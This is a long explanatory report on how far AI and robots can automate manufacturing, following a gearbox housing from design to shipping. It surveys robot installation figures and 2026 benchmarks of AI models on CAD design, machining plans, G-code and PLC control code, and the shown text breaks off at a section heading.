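# How soon AI could automate manufacturing, and how soon robots will be reliable enough for it

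## What automating a factory involves, and how progress is measured

Automating a factory means having machines do the work of making goods. Machines first took over heavy and repetitive handwork, later measuring and control, and in recent years some of the planning. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces this ambition to the flexible manufacturing systems of the mid-1960s, which were automated machining equipment that could adapt to different products. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer-integrated manufacturing connected design software, machining, robots and business systems, but neither approach removed people from the factory.

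Two newer technologies have reopened the question of whether machines could take over the rest. AI systems like those that write software can also work on drawings, machine programs and production schedules. Neural networks trained on examples can control robot arms in tasks that nobody has programmed step by step. If both became good enough and robot hardware were reliable enough, factories could make goods, including more robots and more factories, with little or no human labour. How soon that could happen depends on which parts of factory work people still do and on how one defines the milestone.

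### One part, from drawing to lorry

A gearbox housing is the metal box that holds a gearbox's shafts and gears in line. Foundries usually cast it in aluminium or iron. Its bearing seats have to line up to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, or the gears whine and wear out early.

The work starts with design. An engineer models the housing on a computer and chooses the wall thickness, the ribs, the bolt pattern and the tolerance on every surface that matters. Software calculates the stresses and checks that the parts fit together, but the engineer decides what the housing must withstand and is responsible for the drawing.

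Process planning comes next, and outsiders tend to forget it. A planner has to decide whether to cast the housing or cut it from a block, which surface to machine first, how to grip a hollow part without bending it, and which machine does each operation. Software then works out the cutter's path.

Then the factory needs tooling, which is equipment made only for this part, such as a steel die to shape the molten aluminium, fixtures that clamp every casting in the same position, special cutters and gripper fingers. Machine tools cut the die, and a robot may load those machines. *Press Releases* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade association, includes a photograph of a Fanuc arm feeding a wire-cutting machine, which toolmakers use for hard steel. Toolmakers still design most of the die, fit its halves together and correct it when the trial castings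 come out warped or porous.

People also do most of the machine set-up. A technician bolts down the fixture, loads the cutters, runs a first housing, measures it, and adjusts the program slightly until the part comes out right. A robot in the cell also needs set-up by people. Other photographs in the International Federation of Robotics collection show people entering positions on a hand-held teach pendant and a mechanic setting up a robot's vision system.

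After that, machines do nearly everything for a while. A computer-controlled (CNC) machine tool mills the faces and bores the bearing seats. A robot arm loads the raw castings and removes the finished housings, and a second arm may grind off the sharp edges. Factories buy robots most often for this kind of loading. According to federation data in Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59% of new robots went to handling and machine tending, compared with 16% to welding and soldering.

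Assembly is more of a mix of automated and manual work. On high-volume lines, presses push in the bearings and automatic screwdrivers tighten the bolts, because those parts are rigid and arrive in known positions. People more often do the jobs where parts bend, tangle or vary, such as seating a rubber seal, routing a cable, or finding out why a shaft won't go in.

For inspection, a measuring machine touches the bores with a probe, a camera looks for pores in the casting, and a test rig fills the housing with air to find leaks. Lee and colleagues list quality control, product inspection, equipment maintenance and production scheduling as tasks that used to rely heavily on manual work and that algorithms can now handle. But they also note that a model trained on data from one machine, line or factory often performs poorly on another, and that models that do well in the laboratory run into trouble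 with system integration and real-time demands in production. A camera system that finds pores in one housing may need new examples and new lighting for the next. A quality engineer usually decides what to do about doubtful parts.

Maintenance similarly combines software and manual work. Software can detect early signs of a failing spindle bearing from its vibration and raise an alert before the machine stops, which Lee and colleagues consider a major advance over periodic checks. A mechanic then has to open the machine, remove the old bearing, fit the new one and check the alignment. Repair after an unexpected breakdown is harder still to automate, because the first task is to find out what went wrong.

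Finally, the housings leave the factory. Mobile robots now carry pallets across many factories, but people still drive the trucks in a typical handover described in a caption in the International Federation of Robotics collection. The robots bring the pallets from the depot to the warehouse, where the trucks collect them.

In this chain, how often a job repeats in the same form seems to be the best predictor of whether a machine does it. Machines do the work that recurs with every housing, while people do the work that comes up once per product, changeover or fault. Some of the human work is mostly thinking, such as design, planning and programming, and an AI system could in principle do it from a data centre. The rest requires physical work on site, so better software alone is not enough to automate it.

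### Fixed automation and general-purpose robots

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is a direction or joint in which the arm can move. By this definition every industrial robot is multipurpose, but a factory may use one for a single task. For example, a welding arm in a fenced cell may repeat one program for years, surrounded by clamps, feeders and sensors that suit only one car body. Such a cell is an example of fixed automation, which is machinery set up for one task in a controlled place.

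Fixed automation works by removing variety. If every casting arrives in the same position, the robot doesn't have to work out where to grip, and it can be fast and very repeatable. But the factory has to pay for the engineering again with each new product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fixtures, fencing and programming of a loading cell cost $300,000. That comes to 30 cents per housing over a million housings, but $100 per housing over 3,000, and then it is cheaper to have a person do the loading. This is a large part of the reason robots are much more common in car plants than in small workshops.

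A general-purpose robot, meant to move between many tasks without new machinery, would change that calculation. Humanoids are the best-known kind. Instead of a fixed program, such a robot relies on a learned controller, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations and practice. The hope is that the robot could load housings in the morning and pack boxes in the afternoon once someone had shown it the new job, without the cell being rebuilt. But the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that humanoids competing with traditional automation need to match it on cycle time, energy consumption and maintenance cost. A humanoid that takes three times as long to load the CNC machine has little to offer a plant that makes a million housings a year, and is better suited to a workshop that makes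 3,000.

A production system is autonomous, rather than only automated, if it can deal with unexpected problems without people. If a drill breaks inside a housing, an automated cell stops, switches on a lamp and waits for a technician. An autonomous cell would detect the break, change the drill, set aside the last few housings for checking, adjust the schedule and continue. A plant can run all night with the lights off and still be only automated, if its engineers have set it up so that little goes wrong overnight and people fix the remaining problems in the morning. Most claims about AI in factories concern the step from automated to autonomous, which can happen with fixed machinery as well as with humanoids.

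### How many robots factories have

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use rose 9% to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3 on the same data, gives more precise figures of 603,000 installed and about 5.08 million in use.

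The stock grows by less than the number of robots installed because old ones leave service, as Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* points out. Going by the rounded figures, a 9% rise to 5.08 million adds about 420,000 robots, so roughly 180,000 must have left service during the year, or about three for every ten installed.

China accounted for 354,000 of the installations, or 59%. The International Federation of Robotics puts the United States second with almost 38,500, ahead of Japan, South Korea and Germany. China's installations exceeded its previous record, set the year before, by almost 60,000. The world total rose by only about 61,000, so installations in the rest of the world barely grew. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year. It represents the robot industry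 and has no obvious reason to underestimate that growth.

Factory workers far outnumber industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066, or roughly one for every nine. These densities understate automation somewhat, because CNC machine tools, die-casting presses and bottling lines aren't robots under the ISO definition. But they make it hard to argue that robot arms have already replaced most factory workers, even in the countries that use the most of them.

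### How engineers measure a working station

Engineers judge how well robots work by looking at individual stations, since a count of robots doesn't measure performance. Six measures cover most of the important aspects of a station's performance.

Takt time is the time each station on a production line has to finish its work on one unit. If a housing arrives every 60 seconds, the robot that loads it has 60 seconds. Cycle success rate is the share of task cycles the robot completes correctly without human help. An intervention is any time a person must correct, restart or take over from the robot.

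The other three measures cover how often the machine breaks down and how long it takes to repair. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the machine is working again. Availability is the share of scheduled time the machine can work, and equals MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It can reach a high success rate by moving too slowly to meet the takt time. It can grip perfectly and still need weekly repairs for a worn joint. An arm that has run for years without a mechanical failure can keep dropping housings because its controller miscalculates their position. A company that publishes a success rate without the speed, the hours of operation and the number of interventions leaves out most of what a plant manager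 would ask about.

### Four things that "when" can mean

Much of the disagreement about how soon AI will automate manufacturing comes from people dating different events. At least four are in circulation:

1. *A demonstration.* A machine does the task once, or a few times, usually on video or at a trade fair. This establishes that the task is physically possible for that machine. Viewers seldom learn how many attempts failed.
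2. *Dependable work at one station.* The robot keeps up with the takt time through whole shifts, for months, and needs so few interventions that it saves more labour than it takes up. The evidence is a log of hours, cycles and stoppages.
3. *Wide use across industry.* Many firms install the machine at many sites because it beats the alternatives on cost. Sales and stock figures can settle this, provided that they separate robots at work from robots in laboratories.
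4. *Self-reproduction without human labour.* A production system makes everything it consists of, including replacements for whatever wears out. The share it can make itself is its closure. Yaskawa already has robots that assemble robots, as another of the photographs shows, but assembly comes near the end of a chain that also includes chips, magnets, bearings, castings and ore.

Decades can separate these events. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, unloading hot castings from a die-casting machine, much like the housing job. More than sixty years later, the world has one industrial robot for every 66 manufacturing employees. Learned controllers may spread faster than programmed arms did, partly because software is easy to copy. Still, the date of a demonstration is weak evidence about when wide use will follow.

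Atlas, the humanoid made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, shows how long the gap between a robot's demonstration and its large-scale deployment can be. In October 2024, the company released a video of Atlas moving engine covers from one rack to another without a person steering it, which was a good demonstration of a real car-plant task. Two years later, according to Antena 3, a senior Hyundai official said Boston Dynamics was unlikely to seek a stock-market listing the following year because Atlas had not yet been deployed on a large scale and the company was still losing money. A headline based on only one of these facts could suggest either that humanoids can do factory work or that they are nowhere near ready.

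The rest of the humanoid industry is in a similar position. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the federation's first count of humanoids. It puts sales for industrial and professional use at around 7,000 in 2025, a little over 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots installed that year. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said many of the 7,000 were not doing productive work because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the most important early customers, were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

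*Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher count from the market research firm Interact Analysis, of more than 20,000 humanoids produced in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024. Interact Analysis counts robots produced, while the federation counts robots sold and leaves out consumer and military machines. Wang adds that only around 10% of the robots produced went into real-world applications, which would be about 2,000 machines, and some of those may not be in factories.

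## How AI designs parts and production machinery

AI could probably take over design and process planning sooner than other factory jobs, because engineers already do most of this work on a computer. In late 2026, the best models can draw many single parts correctly and write machining programs that work in simulation. They are much less reliable when several parts have to fit and move together. Very few published tests include cutting metal, so it is hard to know how many of the plans would work on a real machine.

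### From requirement to finished part

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores the exact shape of a part, but a machine tool needs G-code, a list of movements, speeds and tool changes. The table below shows the steps from the first request for a part like the gearbox housing to a corrected G-code program.

| Step | What the AI system receives | What it produces | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
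| Requirement | A request, loads, available space, target price | A list of measurable demands | The engineer or customer |
| Geometry | The demands, or an old drawing | A CAD model, usually as program code | Software that measures the solid |
| Simulation | The CAD model, material data, loads | Stresses, deflections, suggested changes | The limits in the requirement |
| Process and material | The CAD model, quantity, available machines | A choice such as die-cast aluminium | Manufacturing rules, supplier quotes |
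| Tolerances | How the parts fit and move | The permitted error on each surface | Calculation, then trial assembly |
| Fixturing | The shape, the raw stock, the machine | A way to hold the part in each setup | Mostly a machinist's judgement |
| Toolpaths | The CAD model, setups, cutters | G-code | Simulated cutting |
| Test cut | The G-code and a blank | A real part, sensor readings | A measuring machine |
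| Revision | Failed checks and measurements | A changed model, fixture or program | All the earlier checks again |

Software can run many of these checks within minutes, so a model that fails can use the error message to try again quickly. Fixturing and the test cut depend on a person or a real machine. Researchers have mostly built benchmarks for the steps that software can check, and the evidence is much better for those steps.

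### Shapes that look right and parts that fit

Language models usually make CAD geometry by writing a program. In an example from *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026), a model receives a one-sentence request for a flat plate with six evenly spaced bolt holes. The model writes code that builds the solid, and software checks whether the solid is sound and has the right features. The model then gets up to four rounds to correct its mistakes.

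Real industrial parts are harder for models than plates. For *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 17,900 parts from 106 families, including gears, springs and twist drills. They showed models four views of a part and had them write the CAD program for it. The models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, often got the outline about right but missed small features. They also tended to replace twists and sweeps with simple extrusion (pulling a flat outline into a solid). A spring with the right silhouette but the wrong pitch or end coils won't behave as the engineer intended. Every model did worse at changing an existing program than at writing a new one, which matters because a lot of engineering consists of revising earlier designs.

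*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether parts designed by AI models fit together. Models got detailed specifications for 106 designs, such as chairs, tables and card holders, and one attempt at each. A design passed only if its code ran, its solids were closed and didn't overlap, the right components were present and correctly connected, and a vision model judged from drawings that the object could do its job. Code from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, ran for 99% of the designs, but only 58% of the designs met every condition. The pass rate was 35% for the older GPT-5.5, 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 2% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

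That is fast progress, although Dong and colleagues ran Astra through OpenAI's coding tool Codex and the other models through a different service, so some of the difference in results may come from that software. The remaining errors are large by engineering standards. Where software could measure the gap between two mating parts, Astra's gaps differed from the specification by a third of a millimetre on average. That is too much for the bearing seats in the gearbox housing, though it would probably be acceptable in a wooden chair.

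*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), a case study of Astra, reports that Astra is useful for concept design but makes mistakes in how parts connect and how dimensions depend on each other. For example, if an engineer makes a housing 10 mm wider, the bolt holes should move with the wall, but in a badly built CAD model they stay where they were. When Astra revised its own work, it fixed some defects, left others unfixed and sometimes made the geometry worse.

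Models are also poor at matching old drawings to shapes, which they would have to do in most existing factories. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tested six vision-language models on the yes-or-no question of whether a drawing and a picture showed the same part, and none reached 70% accuracy. The six didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so this result may already be out of date.

### Parts that have to carry a load

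A part that fits can still break, so engineers test designs with finite element analysis, in which software divides the shape into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) turned 50 engineering briefs from patents, datasheets, standards and student competitions into tests of this kind. One brief is for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road car. The tubes must have the right diameter, the steel must not yield in a crash, the frame must not bend more than 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and it must carry at least 1.5 times the rollover load before it buckles.

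None of the 400 first attempts by agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement in its brief. After one round of feedback from the analysis, one of another 400 submissions did. GPT-5.5 did better when allowed up to ten attempts per brief, taking 68 minutes on average. It met an average of 60% of the requirements, and met all of them in 9 of the 50 briefs. In one repair it added bracing to a column, and in another it corrected a spacecraft panel's density and mass without changing its outer shape.

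Repeated checking clearly helps. But an average of 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because a frame that meets five of six requirements but buckles is still scrap. Son and colleagues ran these tests before Astra came out, and newer models would presumably do better.

The choice of process and tolerances also depends on the factory. *BenDFM* (2026), a paper on sheet metal bending, separates limits set by a part's shape from limits set by a particular shop's machines and tools. A model trained on the first kind can flag problems early in design, whichever shop makes the part. Training on one shop's limits makes the advice more exact, but it may be wrong for another shop. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for inspection models.

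*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026) is one of the few studies that produced a physical object. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate whether a shop could make a part to the stated tolerances, then tested it on a design full of deliberate beginner's mistakes. These included a sharp inside corner, which a round milling cutter can't reach, and a hole that was too deep for its fixed diameter. After four rounds of changes, the researchers had the corrected part made. They created this single test case themselves, so it shows how the method works more than how reliable it is.

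### A brass part that the models could not plan

The best-known practical test of AI in machining covers how to hold a part and in what order to make the cuts. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who previously machined prototype rocket-engine parts, asked leading models for a detailed plan to make a brass part on a three-axis mill and a two-axis lathe. The part is about 5 mm across and more than ten times as long, with delicate threads, two flats milled on opposite sides, threaded holes near one end and a cross-hole near the other. Karvonen considered it a routine job for most machinists in a prototype shop.

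Most of the models failed before planning began because they couldn't identify the part's features. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5, o1-pro and others missed the flats or the holes, or reported nonexistent holes along the part's length. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, identifying most of the main features in about one in four attempts, but it always missed the small radius at the corner of the flats, which determines the choice of cutter.

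Even when Gemini read the part correctly, it made serious mistakes about the physics of machining it. A long, thin part bends away from the tool or vibrates against it, which machinists call chatter, and Gemini did not account for this. When Karvonen asked about it directly, the model suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end, but that pressure could bow brass this thin and soft. His solution was to start with a bar four times as thick as needed and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut bar supports the part. Textbooks usually advise several light passes instead.

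Gemini also proposed gripping one end in a block, milling the flats, and then turning the block 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole, but the block would still cover the spot for the hole. Other plans called for using a drill that would hit a nearby shoulder, measuring from the rough end of the bar, or letting the finished part drop onto its threads.

Karvonen attributed the failures to missing data. Machinists learn these things from a mentor and from their own mistakes, and rarely write them down because it's quicker to show someone. Programmers don't write down all their reasoning either, but models can learn from their code and its complete history of changes. In machining, the equivalent information is in the physical contact between the tool and the metal, which isn't recorded in the same way.

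His test covers one part, and he judged the answers himself. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. The closest later test is *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the firm Amodo who signs as Andy. He gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 engineering drawings of two lathe parts and scored each machining plan on about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. He generally counted any score below 100% as a failure, because one forgotten step usually ruins the steps after it.

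The models sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. They mostly put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the tolerance band. They also avoided a bar that Andy had included as a trap, which was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to grip. But they mixed up diameters, left the free end unsupported, and often didn't cut far enough along the bar to leave room to separate the finished part. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't improve the scores.

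The big change since 2025 seems to be in vision, from models that couldn't describe a part to models that can usually read a dimensioned drawing. Physical reasoning has improved too, but it's hard to say by how much, because a drawing with written dimensions is easier to read than a picture, and neither lathe part required the awkward change of grip that Gemini couldn't handle.

### Programs for the cutter

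AI has improved most at generating toolpaths. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-4 could write usable G-code only for simple operations such as drilling. *MillBill* (2026) reports results for 100 parts from a public CAD library, 90 of which need cutting from more than one side. It measures the share of the part's surface that is within 0.1 mm of the design after simulated cutting. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own geometry code, scored 94.3%, and one based on Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.0%.

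The researchers' own system reached 97.4% with a much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The language model chooses operations, cutters and speeds, while conventional software calculates every movement, simulates the cut and returns the errors. When the researchers removed the language model and let the software follow standard shop practice, the score fell only to 97.0%. When the small model did everything itself, it scored 7.9%, worse than leaving the block of metal uncut. So nearly all of the performance came from geometry that people had programmed.

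Astra's result is arguably more relevant to how soon AI could automate manufacturing. Astra had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback from the simulator. *MillBill* reports that its own system scored 95.6% after one build, so Astra might have matched or beaten it with equal chances to correct itself. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra was already slightly ahead.

But the score is an average over surface area, so it doesn't show how many parts are usable. A housing with 97% of its surface correct is still scrapped if one bearing seat is gouged. The simulation also leaves out how the machine holds the part, tool bending, vibration and wear. Six of the 100 parts are longer than the travel of a typical machine. *CNCGEN* (2026), which trains a network directly on machining plans, has similar gaps and evaluates material removal on a 4 mm grid.

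These omissions are almost exactly what Karvonen found the models got wrong, so the high scores of 2026 are consistent with his findings. The scores show that AI has become good at the geometric part of machining, but its ability to handle the physical part is still mostly untested.

### Rocket engines from coded rules

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has software called Noyron that generates rocket engines from performance requirements. Metal 3D printers then make the engines. The first was a copper engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, about the weight of half a tonne. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports that the engine worked on the first try, and Airborne Engineering, which runs the British test site, confirms the thrust and a long burn.

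Two methane engines with four times the thrust followed. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, LEAP 71 went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, with no direct human design input. In a statement Davies quotes in TCT Magazine, the company itself claimed only that its kerosene engines now come out right the first time and that it was "close" to the same for methane. Aspire Space (2026) plans to fly a 200 kN engine designed by Noyron. It announced in March that a Shanghai firm had printed the engine and that a firing would follow later in the year.

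Noyron, which news reports call an AI model, appears to have little in common with a language model. 3D Printing Industry describes it as software with physics-based reasoning and engineering knowledge built in. That means engineers wrote down how such an engine works, and the program calculates a shape from those rules. LEAP 71 hasn't published how much of Noyron is machine learning, but public descriptions suggest that most of it is coded rules. "No human design input" is therefore true of each new engine, though people spent years working on the rules.

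The case is still good evidence that software can cut the time needed to design a difficult part from months to weeks, at least in a field with well-understood physics. 3D printing made the task easier because it doesn't require a cutter to reach every surface. A short test firing is also less demanding than factory use, where a machine has to run for years.

Both Noyron and the machining system depend on rules that people programmed. AI models are now very good at programming, so they could plausibly write such rules for pumps, gearboxes or grippers next, and engineers could check the rules instead of each design. LEAP 71's engines show how valuable this would be, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

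### Why a machine is harder than a part

A machine has to perform a task, often thousands of times a day, and its parts affect one another. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to mechanical alarm clocks, that worked in a physics simulation. GPT-6 Astra produced 1 working mechanism out of 46 when given only the written requirements, 8 when it could use a simulator as it liked, and 22 when the researchers' software tested every required function and reported what had gone wrong.

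Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the strongest of the four models tested this way, but it solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All four did worst where parts touch, slide, lock and release. One of Astra's alarm clocks kept time and struck correctly in separate tests, but a wheel ran into the alarm lever once all the parts were in place. A gripper designed by Fable picked up its workpiece but put it down tilted, so the next grasp missed. Both failures are typical of machine design, in that the components work individually but not together.

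The simulation in Zhang and colleagues' test treats parts as rigid, which leaves out much of the difficulty of designing a machine tool. Steel grows by about 0.012 mm per metre for each degree of warming, so a one-metre drive screw that warms by 5 degrees during a shift gets 0.06 mm longer, which is more than the housing's bearing seats allow. The designer also has to deal with bending, vibration, chips, coolant and years of wear, and many remedies for one problem make another worse. For example, a heavier frame is stiffer but slower to move.

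The stations on a production line also depend on each other. Suppose a line has 20 stations in a row, each able to work 98% of the time, with no room to store parts between them. If the stoppages are independent, the line runs only 0.98^20, or about 67%, of the time. The designer can add storage between stations, but it takes up floor space and costs money. Every station also has to meet the same takt time, and next year's product may need a different layout.

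Feedback is also slower for production machinery than for parts. A machinist can measure a bad housing within the hour and cut another, but a badly designed machine may run well for six months before a guideway wears out. Hardly any company can afford to build a whole line twice to compare designs. None of the benchmarks described here includes a machine tool or a complete line. Based on the results for clocks and grippers, AI is likely to help engineers design them long before it can take over the work.

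### Can AI do without shop-floor experience?

If Karvonen is right that AI lacks the unwritten knowledge manufacturing requires, it could remain unable to do factory work for years while it takes over office work. He gives two reasons why the usual way of training models may not work for manufacturing. Success is hard to measure, since a defect may only show up years later as a slightly higher failure rate. Practice is also expensive, as he caused thousands of dollars of damage as a beginner, and one mistake with a large machine can cost hundreds of thousands.

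A machine may not need a mentor if it can try things and measure what happens. Karvonen partly agrees, since machining software can already simulate most cutting operations accurately. The feedback experiments also support this idea, because the load-bearing designs and the mechanisms both improved a great deal when the models got detailed reports of what had failed. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Astra had no successes when it learned only whether a design had passed, although some of those runs ended before it had finished.

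AI can't learn from a simulation about effects the simulation leaves out, such as chatter in a thin brass part. Sensor data might fill that gap. Machine tools can already record the load on the spindle, and *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models for Accurate, Explainable Manufacturing* describes a system that gives language models access to such live data, though so far only to answer operators' questions. Andy suspects that machine shops also have hard drives full of drawings, inspection reports and the G-code that made the parts, which would be excellent training data if anyone collected them.

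AI can also learn from trial cuts. Suppose a brass blank costs $5, a small machine costs $80 an hour, and each attempt takes ten minutes. Twenty attempts would cost about $370. That is a lot for one part but very little for a lesson that every copy of the model can use, whereas a human apprentice's experience stays with the apprentice. A company with a hundred machines fitted with sensors could probably record more chatter in a year than any machinist encounters in a career.

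The reply seems stronger for small parts in common metals, where simulation is good, a mistake costs little and a probe can measure the result within minutes. For these parts, unwritten knowledge looks like missing data that a determined company could collect in a few years, though nobody has yet published a large trial in which a model plans the work, a machine cuts the part and the measurements go back to the model. The argument from experience is more convincing for casting, large dies and whole machines, where each attempt is expensive and results may take months. For the gearbox housing, AI would therefore take over the milling program well before it takes over work on the die.

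## How AI programs and runs a plant

A milling program controls one machine, but a plant also needs software that makes its machines work together. In the gearbox-housing cell, for example, the robot may reach into the machine tool only after the door has opened and the spindle has stopped. AI can already write much of this software, but in the 2026 tests it failed most often when several jobs had to share equipment. In daily operations, plants still use language models mostly to advise people.

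### The layers of control

Engineers usually think of a plant's control system as a stack of layers, with the fastest at the bottom. Sensors detect conditions such as whether a clamp has closed, and drives feed each motor the right current. Above them is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle called a scan many times a second. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Operators watch the whole line through supervisory software. Planners use other software to assign orders to machines and decide when to take a machine out of service.

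| Layer | Example in the housing plant | Typical time to react | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and drives | Hold the spindle at its set speed | Around a millisecond | Help an engineer choose settings beforehand |
| PLC | Release the clamp only once the robot has gripped the housing | Milliseconds | Write the program before it runs |
| Supervisory software | Show that the leak tester has stopped | Seconds | Explain the alarm and suggest a response |
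| Scheduling | Move an urgent order to a free machine | Minutes to days | Propose a new plan |
| Maintenance planning | Replace a worn bearing on Sunday | Days to months | Read the logs and draft the work order |

Language models are too slow for the two lowest layers. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 cm during a 10-millisecond scan. If a model took two seconds to answer, the arm could travel 4 metres, which is further than most arms can reach.

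A faster model wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a model's response time has no dependable upper limit and that its answers can vary. Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 also depend on engineers being able to analyse control logic exhaustively, and they can't do that with a language model. Zhang describes two options. Regulators could accept statistical evidence of safety, as they have begun to do for self-driving cars, or engineers could keep certified conventional code at the lowest level of control and let AI agents work only above it. The second option is much closer to how plants already work.

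AI can still write the code for a fast control loop. Once engineers have tested and approved the program, the controller runs it without an AI model, so AI's usefulness here depends on how often it writes correct code.

### Code that compiles and code that works

Engineers write much of their PLC code in Structured Text, a language similar to Pascal. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan. Across four ways of using the models, 84.0% of the programs compiled, meaning software could translate them into a form the computer can run, but only 72.1% produced the right outputs at every scan. When GPT-5.5 was prompted directly, 96.7% of its programs compiled and 84.4% were correct.

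One of the failures was in a shift register, a row of memory cells in which each cell passes its old value to the next. GPT-4o's program updated the first cell too early, so the new value ran through all four cells at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans, which could be enough to open a clamp in a real plant. A reset then hid the mistake. A test that checked only the final outputs would have missed this failure and most of the others that Chen and colleagues examined.

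Most of these tasks were small, with a median length of 29 lines. When prompted directly, the models got 87% of programs right when the correct version had at most 20 lines, but only 49% when it had more than 80. Many of the tasks also came from public code, which may have been in the models' training data.

Engineers can go further with formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a program always obeys a stated rule. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to test a system from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, in which an AI agent writes code, compiles it, runs it with test inputs and repairs what fails. Averaged over seven models, 72.6% of 117 programs passed. A program passed if the verifier confirmed at least 80% of the required rules, so it could pass and still break one. In a separate check, the verifier returned no result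 for any rule on 32 programs that used timers. The scoring counts a missing result as a failure, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct.

The results were worse when the new code had to fit into an existing project. In 65 tasks based on industrial plants, 89.4% of the programs compiled, but their outputs scored only 52.2 out of 100 for how well they matched those of a correct program. One refinery task called for a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's first version compiled but used 2,500 for both. Running the code exposed the error, and the agent fixed it.

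*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a plant would work, by connecting the code to a simulated plant. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the part, so if the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without it.

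GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases in this simulation. It completed only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment such as a shuttle, so a factory still needs its control engineers. Among the hard cases that ran, its code broke a safety rule in 65% of those about coordinating movement and 32% of those about handling material.

Kim and colleagues had each model write three separate programs per task, without tools or any chance to revise them. A human programmer would test the code and correct it, but four systems that add checking and repair, including a version of SemaPLC, brought no consistent improvement. In one case, an agent's code would not release a part until the receiving device confirmed that it had the part, which could happen only after the release. The agent's own tests contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed them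 and then waited forever.

None of these three studies included GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.5 at designing assemblies. Their scores for hard tasks therefore probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do, though it's hard to say by how much.

Very little evidence comes from real hardware. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) used AI-written code to run a small demonstration plant at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. The plant sorts metal discs by colour and can put inserts into them. After an engineer triggered the compilation and confirmed the transfer to the controller, the plant ran the new sequence. Kersting and Benndorf report no success rate. They also had to explain the plant's layout to the model, because the list of signals didn't show where the disc magazines were or which way the belt moved, things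 an engineer beside the machine could see.

Kersting and Benndorf also cite a much better figure for Spec2Control, a system built around ABB's control software. It made 98.6% of the connections in its control diagrams correctly and, according to its developers, cut engineering effort by at least 94%. But at that accuracy, if errors were independent, a diagram with 50 connections would have only about an even chance of being entirely correct, so someone still has to find any wrong connections.

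### Agents in working plants

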